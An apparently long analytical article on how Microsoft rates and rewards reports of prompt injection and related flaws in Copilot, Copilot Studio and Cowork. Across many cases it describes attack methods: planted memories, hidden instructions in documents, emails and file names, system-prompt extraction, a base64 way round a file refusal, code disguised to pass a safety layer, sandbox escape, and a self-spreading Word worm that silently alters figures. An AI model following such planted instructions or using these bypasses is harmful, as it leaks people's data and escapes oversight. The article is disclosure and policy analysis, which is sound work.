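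Rehberger submitted five tickets in all. Besides the leak through the preview, he showed that a document could add false memories to Microsoft 365 Copilot or delete real ones, and that an uploaded file could do something similar to consumer Copilot. In his most serious demonstration, a planted memory made Copilot leak any password the user later pasted into a chat. Microsoft told him it had fixed the memory attacks in December 2025.

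The CVE record names only Microsoft 365 Copilot and describes only the disclosure of information. It does not mention planted memories, which could outlast the document that created them. As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that memory actions left no entries in the audit log, so a company checking for planted memories would have to look through each employee's saved memories.

Another of Rehberger's attacks made Copilot in the Edge browser open a web address containing information it had stored about the user. When he tried the attack again before the conference, Copilot blocked the document. Microsoft told him it had reproduced the attack a few months earlier but no longer could. Rehberger thinks better filtering of what Copilot reads is the most likely explanation. Such a filter may only make an attack less likely to succeed, so Microsoft's failure to reproduce this one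 is less reassuring than the removal of links from diagrams.

### "Not severe" and "not in a paid programme"

When MSRC told Rehberger in January 2024 that his finding had low severity, he responded with evidence. More evidence could not have earned Logue a bounty, because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the bounty program. Microsoft normally doesn't start work on a fix for a finding it rates low, but it fixed Logue's leak within six weeks even though it paid nothing for it.

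In the terms of the temporary bounty, Microsoft justified its limits by saying that bounties should uncover significant flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers". That is a good reason not to pay for invisible characters alone, but it doesn't justify excluding Logue's attack, whose impact he had demonstrated on a product that companies pay for. Microsoft requires personal accounts for tests under the standing Copilot programme, and it may have wanted to keep outsiders from experimenting in workplace systems, where a mistake could expose an employer's data. It has since largely stopped restricting bounties by product.

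Rehberger doesn't complain about money in either post. His dispute with MSRC in 2024 was about severity, and afterwards he wanted technical details. In 2026 he thanked MSRC for its help with his reports. He kept testing Microsoft 365 Copilot while the consumer bounty didn't cover it, and both times the work led to a conference talk. Aim, which found EchoLeak, and Varonis, which found SearchLeak, sell security products and gain publicity from such findings.

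In the summer of 2025, the same skill and the same number of clicks earned thousands of dollars on consumer Copilot and nothing on the assistant that reads company email, so someone who depends on bounties had good reason to work on consumer Copilot. This matters for Microsoft's defence, which relies partly on blocking "known data exfiltration methods", because someone has to make a method known, whether it uses a link, a diagram or a font, before Microsoft can block it this way.

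Microsoft also has less control over the publication of attacks on products that have no bounty. A finder who sets a deadline for the fix forfeits any bounty, but for these products there is none to forfeit. Even so, Rehberger dropped the attack from his talk in April 2024 when Microsoft asked for more time.

Low ratings for partial findings create a different incentive, to hold a report back until the whole attack works. While the finder waits, the weakness stays open and someone else may report it first. Under the rules of October 2026, Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission, so a finder who reported as early as Rehberger did in 2025 would risk being judged Not Complete. He demonstrated the full attack 34 days later, within the 90 days in which Microsoft may, at its discretion, add to an award.

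## Reports that Microsoft closed as not being vulnerabilities

When MSRC rated Rehberger's first report low, he could come back with a complete attack. But when John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four findings in Copilot, Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026). The dispute reached the press in early January 2026.

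### Russell's four reports

Russell got Copilot to reveal its system prompt in two of the findings, once by direct injection through his own request and once by indirect injection through planted text that Copilot read.

The third finding was a way around Copilot's refusal to accept certain types of file. Russell converted a refused file to base64, which represents any file as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, and uploaded the result as plain text. He could then rebuild the original inside the session and have Copilot analyse it. The technology company TecnetOne reports that this finding drew the most attention. In the fourth finding, Russell ran commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code.

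Microsoft gave one answer for all four findings, saying it had checked them against the AI bug bar and found that they crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or higher privileges. The table pairs each finding with the reason and the rule that seem to fit it best.

| Finding | Likely ground for refusal | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
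| System prompt revealed by the user's own request | Affects only the user's session | The AI bug bar excludes system prompt extraction |
| System prompt revealed by planted text | Exposes nobody's data | The same exclusion |
| Refused file type uploaded as encoded text | Crosses no boundary | A vulnerability must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Commands run in the Linux environment | Crosses no boundary | The same definition |

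Other security professionals disagreed about the findings. One recalled a Word document with hidden instructions that had made Copilot behave erratically and crash. Others replied that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and that developers would find it hard to eliminate prompt injection without making the assistant less useful. Russell answered that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had refused the same inputs, so he blamed Copilot's input checks.

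Russell's comparison shows that an assistant can refuse those particular inputs. It doesn't show that Claude would refuse the same requests if they were worded differently, or whether the model or the software around it made the difference. HackingPassion reports that Microsoft enabled Claude models by default inside Copilot for most business customers on 7 January 2026, so someone could have distinguished between the two explanations by repeating the tests with Claude in Copilot.

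But this argument largely doesn't address Microsoft's reason for refusing. Microsoft said that the behaviour harmed nobody, not that it was unable to stop it, and the behaviour could be harmless even if every other assistant blocked it.

### Behaviour that Microsoft expects

"Expected" can mean either that Microsoft built the product to do something or that Microsoft knows the product will sometimes do something unwanted. Copilot running code in its Linux environment is expected in the first sense, because Microsoft provided the environment for that purpose. Copilot following instructions in a stranger's document is expected only in the second sense. Microsoft didn't want this to happen, but it accepts that the risk exists whenever an attacker controls part of the input to a model trained to follow instructions.

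"By design" is a good answer to the first kind of report. If Microsoft offers to run a user's Python code, being able to run code is not a vulnerability. The bounty program excludes reports in which a model only pretends to run code, but Russell's fourth finding would probably have been rejected even with proof that the commands really ran, because the environment is meant to run code.

Microsoft's position on the system prompt has support from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP doesn't consider exposure of the prompt inherently a vulnerability. The danger comes from sensitive data in the prompt, or from developers relying on the prompt to enforce security rules. Attackers can also work out many of the rules by talking to the assistant and watching what it refuses.

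This deals with Russell's direct injection fairly well. The indirect injection is harder to dismiss, because if a document can make Copilot recite its rules, Copilot will follow instructions in a document. Revealing the rules may be harmless, but another document might instruct Copilot to find a contract.

MSRC would presumably answer that the finder should demonstrate that next order so that MSRC can rate it. This is consistent with the bug bar and spares MSRC from guessing what an attack might become. But it means the finder has to build the harmful version before anyone at Microsoft has to take the weakness seriously. Rehberger needed 24 days to do this in 2024, and a finder with less time or skill might give up.

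### No boundary crossed

A security boundary separates parties with different rights, such as two customers of the same service, and the vendor promises that nobody can cross it without permission. Many product restrictions aren't security boundaries, and the dispute over Russell's file is mostly about whether a file-type restriction is one.

Microsoft has the better argument if the restriction exists to protect Copilot. Base64 can turn any file into text, so a filter on file types can't keep determined users from submitting a file's contents as text. Blocking base64 wouldn't help much, since users could choose or invent another encoding. The protection has to come from the isolated environment where Copilot handles the file.

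The reply is stronger if an employer relies on the restriction. A company might have written its data policy in the belief that its staff can't give Copilot certain kinds of file. The company expects the restriction to stop the user, so the fact that everything happened in the user's own session doesn't reassure it. Microsoft could reasonably tell the company to use proper data controls instead, but the company first needs to know that the file filter isn't a proper data control.

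MSRC does see a boundary in a case reported by the Dutch security company Eye Security. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to the workplace version of Copilot that added a sandbox for running Python. Eye Security's researchers could run Linux commands there as an ordinary user, much as Russell did later. They then noticed that a script with root rights (full control of the system) looked for a helper program in a folder that the ordinary user could change. They put their own program in that folder, and the script ran it as root.

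Bernard said the researchers gained "absolutely nothing" from root access. They found no interesting files or logs, and Microsoft had patched every known way of breaking out of the sandbox.

Eye Security reported the flaw on 18 April 2025. On 25 July, MSRC told the company that Microsoft had fixed it and closed the case as Moderate. Eye Security received an acknowledgement on Microsoft's website but no money, because only Important and Critical findings qualified for an award. The consumer Copilot bounty had accepted Moderate findings since February, so eligibility again depended on which product had the flaw. Microsoft also fixed this flaw, so its 2023 description of how MSRC closes Moderate cases was evidently no longer reliable.

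Eye Security and Russell both ran commands in an isolated environment, and neither reached anyone else's data. Harm alone doesn't easily explain why MSRC rated Eye Security's finding Moderate and decided that Russell's was not a vulnerability. The likely explanation is that Eye Security went from an ordinary user to root, crossing a boundary that Linux enforces. MSRC seems to have counted that as a vulnerability even though root access exposed nothing of value.

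This is sensible, since the sandbox might contain something valuable after the next update. Bernard noticed that a program for outgoing web traffic was already installed there but apparently not yet in use. But the same reasoning would apply to some of the findings that MSRC rejects for lack of impact.

### Harm that reaches only the attacker

Microsoft normally doesn't rate or pay for reports of prompt injection that affects only the person who carries it out. The best reason is that people have always been able to misuse their own software. Someone who types nonsense into a spreadsheet gets a nonsensical total, which isn't a security problem. Millions of chatbot users can produce similar results by accident, and many of those results look alarming in a screenshot.

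The exclusion works less well when someone other than the user has an interest in what the product does. Korman's audit log report is the clearest example. No outsider took part, so MSRC could have described the case as limited to the user's own session. Instead, it rated the flaw Important because the employer lost a record it depended on.

All four of Russell's findings raise the question of whether anyone besides the user relies on the restriction that failed. Microsoft itself would be the one relying on the system prompt staying secret, and it seems content to do without that. Microsoft and its other customers would be the ones relying on the restriction on sandbox commands, and the sandbox protected them as long as it held. Only the failure of the file restriction could give an employer a real complaint, which may partly explain why it attracted so much of the debate.

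### Protections that users must apply

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Its chat feature, Copilot Chat, works inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a project folder with instructions in a file's name. When a developer opens the folder and sends any message, even just "hello", Copilot Chat follows the instructions, runs a program from the folder and sends the contents of a file on the developer's computer to an outside server.

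Tenable rated the flaw Medium and reported it through MSRC. Microsoft responded by pointing to Workspace Trust, the editor feature that lets developers say whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a folder. If they say no, the folder opens in a restricted mode that prevents much of the editor's automatic behaviour.

Microsoft's position is based on an old problem in programming, which is that a malicious project can contain a build script that steals files as soon as the developer runs it, with no AI involved. Microsoft treats Workspace Trust as the security boundary, so a developer who trusts a project has accepted that risk. On this view, a prompt injection that also runs code from the project gives an attacker little that was not already available.

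The best reply is that people can trust a project's authors without trusting all the text in the folder. Large projects accept files from strangers, and developers download data from customers or the web. An experienced programmer might check a stranger's script before running it, but is unlikely to think of checking a picture's file name. The editor also prompts developers to trust the folder before they know what is in it. Refusing disables features they need for ordinary work, and many people will agree out of habit.

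The closure also seems inconsistent with MSRC's handling of EchoLeak, where the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question and MSRC didn't count it as user interaction. Tenable's victim only has to write "hello". Even if MSRC counted the earlier trust decision as interaction, the suggested rating in the AI bug bar for the theft of another user's data would still be Important. Microsoft can conclude that there is no vulnerability only by treating that decision as permission for everything that follows.

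Microsoft treated a flaw in Copilot for Outlook differently, giving it a CVE number (CVE-2026-55145) and issuing a fix. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in outside emails could make the assistant change meeting times in a daily summary, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, or report that the organisation was under cyberattack. The fix works only if the organisation has switched on a setting in Exchange Online that marks outside senders.

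An issue can count as a vulnerability even if customers have to apply a protection themselves. For Outlook, Microsoft had to change the product and customers needed to be told about the setting, whereas Workspace Trust already existed and the editor already prompted users about it. That difference is real, but it matters less to a developer who doesn't know that a file name can contain instructions that an AI model will follow.

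The Outlook case is also unusual because its CVE covers a wrong meeting time and a false alarm, which would normally be content issues, together with the leak of internal material. Someone who can make Copilot say something false may therefore do well to check whether the same method can also leak information before reporting it to MSRC.

### A harmless step in a longer attack

A year after Bernard's report, researchers did break out of Copilot's sandbox. In *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, Knight (2026) reported on 6 August that they needed only a single Word document to get from the sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

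Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of the data security company Rubrik, made this discovery. Copilot's safety layer at first blocked some of the team's code, because it inferred the code's purpose from its appearance. The team disguised the code as a harmless performance test, and Copilot ran it. They could then run whatever they liked inside the sandbox, which is roughly what Russell had reported. Cato's ReLeak research that summer also extracted data from Copilot's code interpreter.

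These cases support the main objection to closing reports of harmless findings, which is that the findings are harmless only while some other protection holds. A finding that MSRC was right to close can become exploitable a few months later, when a new feature or flaw gives the attacker the missing step. By then the finder is working on other things, and the next engineer may have trouble finding the closed report.

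Microsoft would answer that it should rate and fix the escape, not the ability to run code in the sandbox, which was a feature both before and after the escape. If MSRC treated every feature that an attacker might find useful as a vulnerability, it would have to include Copilot's ability to read email.

Microsoft's severity table for Windows includes a rule for a similar problem. If a vulnerability combines with by-design behaviour to produce a more serious class of vulnerability, Microsoft rates it in the more serious class. For example, suppose a flaw lets an ordinary program write a file to a folder where it shouldn't, and Windows, by design, runs anything in that folder with administrator rights. The flaw looks minor alone, but MSRC would rate it as a way to gain administrator rights.

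Applied to Copilot, this rule would raise the severity of a sandbox escape. An attacker can use an escape only if they can already run code inside the sandbox. Copilot provides that ability by design, so MSRC should rate the escape by what an attacker could reach by combining the two. Russell's finding would still get no rating, because the rule counts by-design behaviour only when it is combined with a vulnerability.

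The Windows rule also doesn't help when every part of an attack works as designed, which is close to the normal situation in prompt injection. Copilot is supposed to read email from strangers, search the user's files and, until Microsoft removes the ability, display links. The AI bug bar works better here because Microsoft bases the severity on the resulting security impact. A complete attack that steals another user's data without a click is Critical even if the engineers can't identify any broken part.

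The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak as three weaknesses, each enabling the next, and Microsoft gave the whole chain one Critical rating. So MSRC takes chains into account once somebody has assembled one, but reporting a single weakness still earns the finder little or nothing.

Leaving the links alone weakens security. If an attack has to get past three independent safeguards and each fails one time in ten, the attack succeeds one time in a thousand. With only two safeguards, it succeeds one time in a hundred. Real safeguards are rarely independent, since one clever disguise may get an attack past several of them, but that is a reason to want more.

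Microsoft can act on a finding without calling it a vulnerability. Its Edge browser, for example, loaded saved passwords into memory when it started. The reported attack was outside Microsoft's threat model because the attacker first needed administrative control of the device, but Microsoft changed Edge anyway. In notes for a security podcast, GRC quotes Edge's security lead, Gareth Evans, on looking beyond "whether something meets the bar for a security issue" to other places where Microsoft can reduce exposure.

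This seems the best treatment for a finding like Russell's indirect injection. The engineers could use the finding to test Copilot's defences even though MSRC had given it no severity rating. A public acknowledgement would give the finder some of the credit they would want for that.

### The Word worm

In the summer of 2026 Måløy published an attack whose report MSRC accepted, though it might easily have refused it. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot change the document it is writing and copy the instructions into it. A colleague who later uses the new document as a source passes the instructions on again, even without the original file. The attack therefore behaves like a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself.

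In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a quarterly report and didn't tell the user about the change or the copying. The user didn't necessarily have to choose the malicious document, because Copilot could find it while searching the user's OneDrive, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026).

Måløy reported the worm on 6 March 2026, and MSRC opened a case three days later. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and released a first mitigation on 3 April. On 9 April, Måløy found that the mitigation stopped his original wording but not a new version of the attack, which altered financial figures. MSRC opened a second case the next day. Måløy delayed publication until 15 July at Microsoft's request.

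On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it had offered as the fix. A day later Måløy got the attack to work again on a different model, GPT-5.6, the newest available. His test showed that a fix made by upgrading the model may not survive the next upgrade. He gave Microsoft about two more weeks and published on 28 July, after 144 days, without including the exact wording of his attack.

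Microsoft told the press that it had "addressed the findings", but Måløy wrote that the attack still worked with all current mitigations in place. Both statements can be true if Microsoft meant only the particular prompts he had sent, though customers probably read Microsoft's statement more broadly.

Neither TechRadar nor iTnews gives a severity rating or a CVE for the worm, and the AI bug bar makes a rating hard to predict. Halved figures look like influence on the output, to which the bug bar assigns no severity. But the attack also damages the integrity of a document that someone else will rely on, and Microsoft's general definition of a vulnerability includes integrity. MSRC could also have called the copying a privileged action on the user's behalf. MSRC opened two cases and Microsoft's product teams worked on both, so it did not treat the worm as merely expected behaviour.

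Måløy thinks that a complete fix is hard because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement. Some of Russell's critics made a related argument for why his findings weren't vulnerabilities. Microsoft accepted Måløy's report anyway, which suggests that the difficulty of a fix doesn't determine whether MSRC accepts a report.

### Whether Microsoft is unusual

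The 2025 study of 264 vendors' disclosure policies, introduced in the section on the AI bug bar, gives the broadest comparison. Its researchers recorded what each vendor accepted and also examined the attitudes that vendors showed in their policies. They found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

The researchers counted 46 vendors that actively clarified how they handle AI flaws, 115 that were silent on the subject and 103 that were restrictive. They concluded that the policies had lagged behind both the 1,130 AI incidents and the 359 academic publications they compared them with. Microsoft publishes a severity table, a bounty and a list of exclusions for AI, so security researchers can at least see the rule it is applying. Most vendors in the study didn't offer that.

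The other large AI companies refuse many of the same reports. Google's October 2023 criteria for AI bugs excluded jailbreaks and false content that people produce in their own session. Google accepted extraction of a system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. That is close to OWASP's view and slightly less strict than Microsoft's blanket exclusion. Google also accepted injections into tools whose answers lead directly to decisions about other people. Microsoft's first AI bug bar, also from 2023, took such decisions into account, but the current one does not.

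In October 2025 Google opened a separate reward programme for AI. It focused on attacks that change a victim's account or data, or that steal sensitive information. Google wanted jailbreaks and other content problems reported through the feedback buttons in its products instead. A month earlier, it had declined to act on a report from the security company FireTail that its Gemini assistant followed instructions written in invisible characters. Google regarded this as social engineering, which means tricking a person. Rehberger had reported an attack using the same kind of characters to Microsoft in 2024, and FireTail found that such attacks no longer worked on Copilot.

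OpenAI's bounty rules are the closest match for Russell's fourth finding. When the programme opened in 2023, OpenAI excluded the content of model prompts and responses. It later told researchers that running code inside its Python sandbox was an intended feature, and that they had to show they had escaped the sandbox. In March 2026 OpenAI added a safety bounty for third-party injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Microsoft has no such threshold, so an injection that succeeds one time in five could still count for MSRC but not for OpenAI.

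Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, so a prompt that someone extracts from them is usually already public. Anthropic has also had trouble telling a content issue from a data leak. In October 2025 Rehberger reported that planted instructions could make Claude's code interpreter send a user's data to an attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. Five days later it told him that this kind of data theft was in scope and that closing the report had been a process error.

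## Agents that customers build and who answers for their flaws

Microsoft decides what its own Copilot assistants read and what they can do. With Copilot Studio, its platform for building AI agents, customers make many of those decisions. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the work as writing some instructions in plain English and pressing a few buttons. The builder needs no programming skills and may be an employee in sales or support.

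The builder chooses which data the agent can search, which tools it can use (such as those for sending email or changing a record) and what triggers it. The trigger might be a customer writing to a support address or filling in a form. Microsoft supplies the default settings, the filters against prompt injection and the software that passes incoming messages to the model.

When a stranger's message takes control of an agent that a customer built, Microsoft and the customer have usually both contributed. Microsoft's platform let the message steer the model, and the customer gave the agent access to something worth stealing. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft argues that the user's access rights limit the damage. That argument is much weaker for customer-built agents, because the person writing to the agent may be the attacker, and the agent can often read far more than that person could.

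### An email that returned customer records

In early 2025 the security company Zenity copied a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft had shown McKinsey's agent on its YouTube channel as an example of what customers could build. The agent read customers' emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right employee. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, Zenity connected its replica to a test version of Salesforce, which companies use to store customer records.

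Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its data sources and tools. They then told it by email to reply with the contents of one source, a file about customer accounts, and it did. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity found that the agent could send about a hundred at a time. Another email made the agent fetch records from Salesforce and send back dozens, as many as fitted into one message.

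This attack is zero-click by any definition, because the attacker's email started the agent directly and nobody at the company would have had to do anything. In EchoLeak, the victim still had to ask Copilot a question.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. MSRC confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and closed the case on 24 April, 62 days after the report, when Microsoft released a fix. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical and, on 28 April, awarded Zenity $8,000. MSRC treated the finding as a flaw in Copilot Studio, even though the researchers had attacked an agent they built themselves.

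Microsoft didn't explain the fix. Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that recognises injected instructions and keeps them from reaching the agent. The original emails stopped working, but Zenity warned that someone could word the same request differently. If a new wording gets past the classifier, the agent can still email the records to a stranger.

The flaw doesn't seem to have received a CVE. stack.watch's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a list of published vulnerabilities, has two entries for the product from 2024 and none from 2025. This looks like an exception to Microsoft's promise to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws. Perhaps Microsoft considered a better classifier an improvement to its defences rather than a fix for a particular flaw, but that would be hard to reconcile with a Critical rating and a bounty.

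### Whether the builder was to blame

Zenity called its demonstration agent "misconfigured" on a page promoting its own protection for Copilot Studio. The agent had privileged access, yet untrusted people could message it without logging in. Zenity Labs also criticised McKinsey for letting any email start the original agent, and advised builders to list the exact addresses that can start an agent.

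Such a list would work for an agent that handles invoices from six suppliers, but not for one that handles customer service, where many messages come from strangers.

The agent's freedom to email anyone is easier to criticise, because its job was to forward requests to employees and it had no obvious need to write to people outside the company. If the builder had restricted it to company addresses, the attacker would have received nothing by email even after taking control of the model. But the people Copilot Studio is meant for may not think of this, and Zenity was copying an example that Microsoft had used to promote the platform.

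Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* suggests that companies let only a limited group build agents and that they review each agent before publication. It leaves preventing prompt injection to Microsoft, since other security companies can work only with the interfaces and data that Microsoft gives them. The article expresses caution about researchers who exaggerate findings to promote their employers, but treats this finding as serious because MSRC did.

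### A travel agent that gave away a trip

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent whose flaws could more plausibly be blamed entirely on its builder. Tenable built the agent to let customers book trips and change reservations, filled a SharePoint file with invented names and credit card numbers, and wrote instructions restricting what the agent could do.

The agent refused to list its tools until Tenable's researchers reworded the request as a prompt injection. They then simply asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details for all three. Tenable had chosen a tool that retrieves one record at a time, but the agent used it three times. With another injection, the researchers changed a price from $1,000 to $0.

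Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* puts much of the blame on overly broad permissions. Anyone who could talk to the agent could ask for any reservation, and the only barrier Tenable describes was the agent's written instructions. A website that showed customers any booking whose number they typed in would have the same flaw without any AI. Limiting the tool to one record per conversation wouldn't have helped much, because an attacker could have gone through the numbers one by one. Users could change the price because the permission to edit a reservation covered every field in it.

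There is no sign that MSRC assessed this finding. Tenable mentions no report to Microsoft and no rating, CVE or fix. All its advice is for companies that build agents, which it says should keep sensitive data in separate stores and let an agent change only the fields it needs to. Tenable had sent MSRC other findings, including the one about file names in GitHub Copilot Chat, so it probably didn't regard this one as Microsoft's to fix.

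### CVE-2026-21520

Capsule Security, a start-up that sells checks on what agents do while they run, found a flaw in Copilot Studio. A company might use a Copilot Studio agent to process enquiries submitted through a SharePoint form. Capsule put instructions in the form's comments field, and the agent emailed customer data from SharePoint to an outside address. That data could include names, addresses and phone numbers.

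Copilot Studio had joined the text from the form directly to the agent's instructions, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a VentureBeat article reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app. Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. Software for preventing data leaks didn't stop it because the agent was authorised to send email through Outlook. The article's title refers to Capsule's tests of the flaw, not to a failure of the fix.

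Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December, fixed it on 15 January 2026 and published CVE-2026-21520 a week later. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the MSRC severity as Critical, which fits the AI bug bar because the attack needs no action by the victim. Microsoft gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5 in the official CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), with the same main metric values that NIST chose for EchoLeak.

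Capsule called the decision to issue a CVE for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform "highly unusual". EchoLeak had received a CVE, but it affected a product that Microsoft had designed entirely itself. In this case, Microsoft could have blamed the customer for connecting a public form, private data and outgoing email. By assigning a CVE to Copilot Studio, it accepted that the platform itself was flawed. However, Microsoft's policy was already to issue a CVE once MSRC had rated such a flaw Critical. It is harder to explain why Zenity's similar finding, also rated Critical, apparently received no CVE.

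CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the fix required no action from customers. But the CVE record doesn't mention forms or email, so companies couldn't tell which agents to check until Capsule published its findings on 15 April, twelve weeks later. The VentureBeat article advised them to look for signs of an attack between 24 November and 15 January. That period may be too short, since it starts on the day Capsule found the flaw, and an attacker could have found it earlier.

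Capsule had also found a similar attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. It had not issued a CVE by the time Capsule published. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, objected that "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent". Paz has a product to sell, but Salesforce did leave customers to find and turn on a protection that it could have turned on by default. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reported that Salesforce then made approval the default for agents' email actions.

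### Skills in Copilot Cowork

Some customers extend a Microsoft agent instead of building their own. In Copilot Cowork, users can install a Skill, a package of instructions that may include scripts. They can write the Skill themselves, get it from a colleague or download it from the internet.

PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how a hostile Skill could let an attacker take emails, SharePoint files, chat histories and data from connected services, and continue after the user pressed the stop button. PromptArmor, which assesses the security of AI products, reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

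PromptArmor does not report a severity rating, CVE or bounty. If MSRC counted installing the Skill as user interaction, the bug bar would suggest a rating of Important, and Microsoft's policy would not have guaranteed a CVE. The user made a mistake by installing a stranger's code, but Microsoft's decision to act on the report is understandable because its sandbox was built to stop such code from contacting outside servers and failed to do so.

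PromptArmor's earlier report, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, concerns a design choice. Cowork normally asks before sending an email, but PromptArmor found that it didn't when the user was the recipient. An injected instruction could put links to the user's files into such an email, and opening it passed the links to an attacker, who could then download the files. The attack worked in all five trials.

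PromptArmor published this to warn users, describing it as a risk in the system's design rather than a specific bug. PromptArmor reports no decision by MSRC. Under the bug bar, however, a missing approval step could have the same severity as a programming error if both let an attacker take another user's files.

### The exclusion for user-created agents

Microsoft ran a temporary bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot during the 2026 hacking contest. It excluded "Vulnerabilities in a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation", flaws based on user configuration, and flaws in user-created applications. Copilot Studio wasn't on the list of covered products.

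This exclusion has a practical reason. A researcher could build an agent with access to invented secrets, leave out every protection and report that the agent gives the secrets away. Anyone could produce hundreds of such reports, and Microsoft couldn't fix the agents without taking control of them from their builders.

The exclusion covers vulnerabilities "in" the agent, so it shouldn't apply when a researcher builds an agent to demonstrate a flaw in the platform. A flaw in Copilot Studio is hard to demonstrate without one. But the demonstration agent will often be insecure too, as Zenity's was, and Microsoft doesn't explain what happens when both the agent and the platform are flawed. Researchers would help their case by repeating the attack on an agent with sensible restrictions, because a success there couldn't be explained by the builder's mistakes alone.

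The exclusion applies only to payment under that programme. MSRC may still consider an excluded issue a vulnerability, and Microsoft noted that a report outside the programme's scope might earn a standard award.

### When an unsafe default is the platform's flaw

A fair test is whether a competent builder could have built an agent to do the same job without the same exposure. The table applies this test to the five findings.

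| Finding | What the builder or user could have done | What only Microsoft could change | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's email | Limit outgoing email and access to records | How well the platform blocks injections | Critical, fixed, $8,000 |
| Tenable's travel agent | Check who is asking and protect the price field | Little | None |
| Capsule's form | Limit outgoing email and access to data | How the platform passes form text to the model | Critical, fixed, CVE |
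| PromptArmor's sandbox bypass | Avoid Skills from strangers | The sandbox's network restrictions | Mitigated |
| PromptArmor's message without approval | Avoid Skills from strangers | Whether Cowork asks first | None |

By this test, the builder is responsible for the flaw Tenable found, and Microsoft is responsible for the bypass of Cowork's sandbox. Microsoft is also mainly responsible for the flaw Capsule found, because a careful builder could have reduced the harm but couldn't have changed how Copilot Studio combined a stranger's comment with the agent's instructions.

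Defaults are harder to judge because the builder could change them but often doesn't. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* notes that web chat with these agents doesn't require a login by default. This is convenient for an agent that tells the public when a shop is open, but the unchanged setting becomes dangerous if someone later connects the agent to customer records.

Copilot Studio could in principle detect that combination, because the builder sets up both the chat and the connection there. If it lets the builder publish such an agent without a warning, it is reasonable to treat the unsafe default as Microsoft's flaw. Most of the responsibility moves to the builder if they publish despite a clear warning. The warning would have to name the danger, for example that anyone on the internet could ask for these records. General advice in the documentation to configure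 agents securely wouldn't be enough.

According to the VentureBeat article, most agents in use combine private data, text from outsiders and a way to send messages out, because that makes them useful. Blocking this combination altogether would therefore be too strict. A safer default would allow it but keep email within the company until the builder chooses to allow outside recipients. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) advises companies to set similar limits themselves, but a default would also protect companies that haven't read this advice.

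Responsibility is clearer when Cowork sends messages without approval. PromptArmor found that users had no setting to change this behaviour, so they can't be responsible for leaving a protection off.

The 2026 programme also excluded flaws that Microsoft addressed by updating its documentation without changing the product, which gave the company considerable control over who answers for a flaw. A report of an unsafe default could earn a bounty if Microsoft changed the default, but would normally earn nothing if Microsoft only added a paragraph telling builders to change it themselves.
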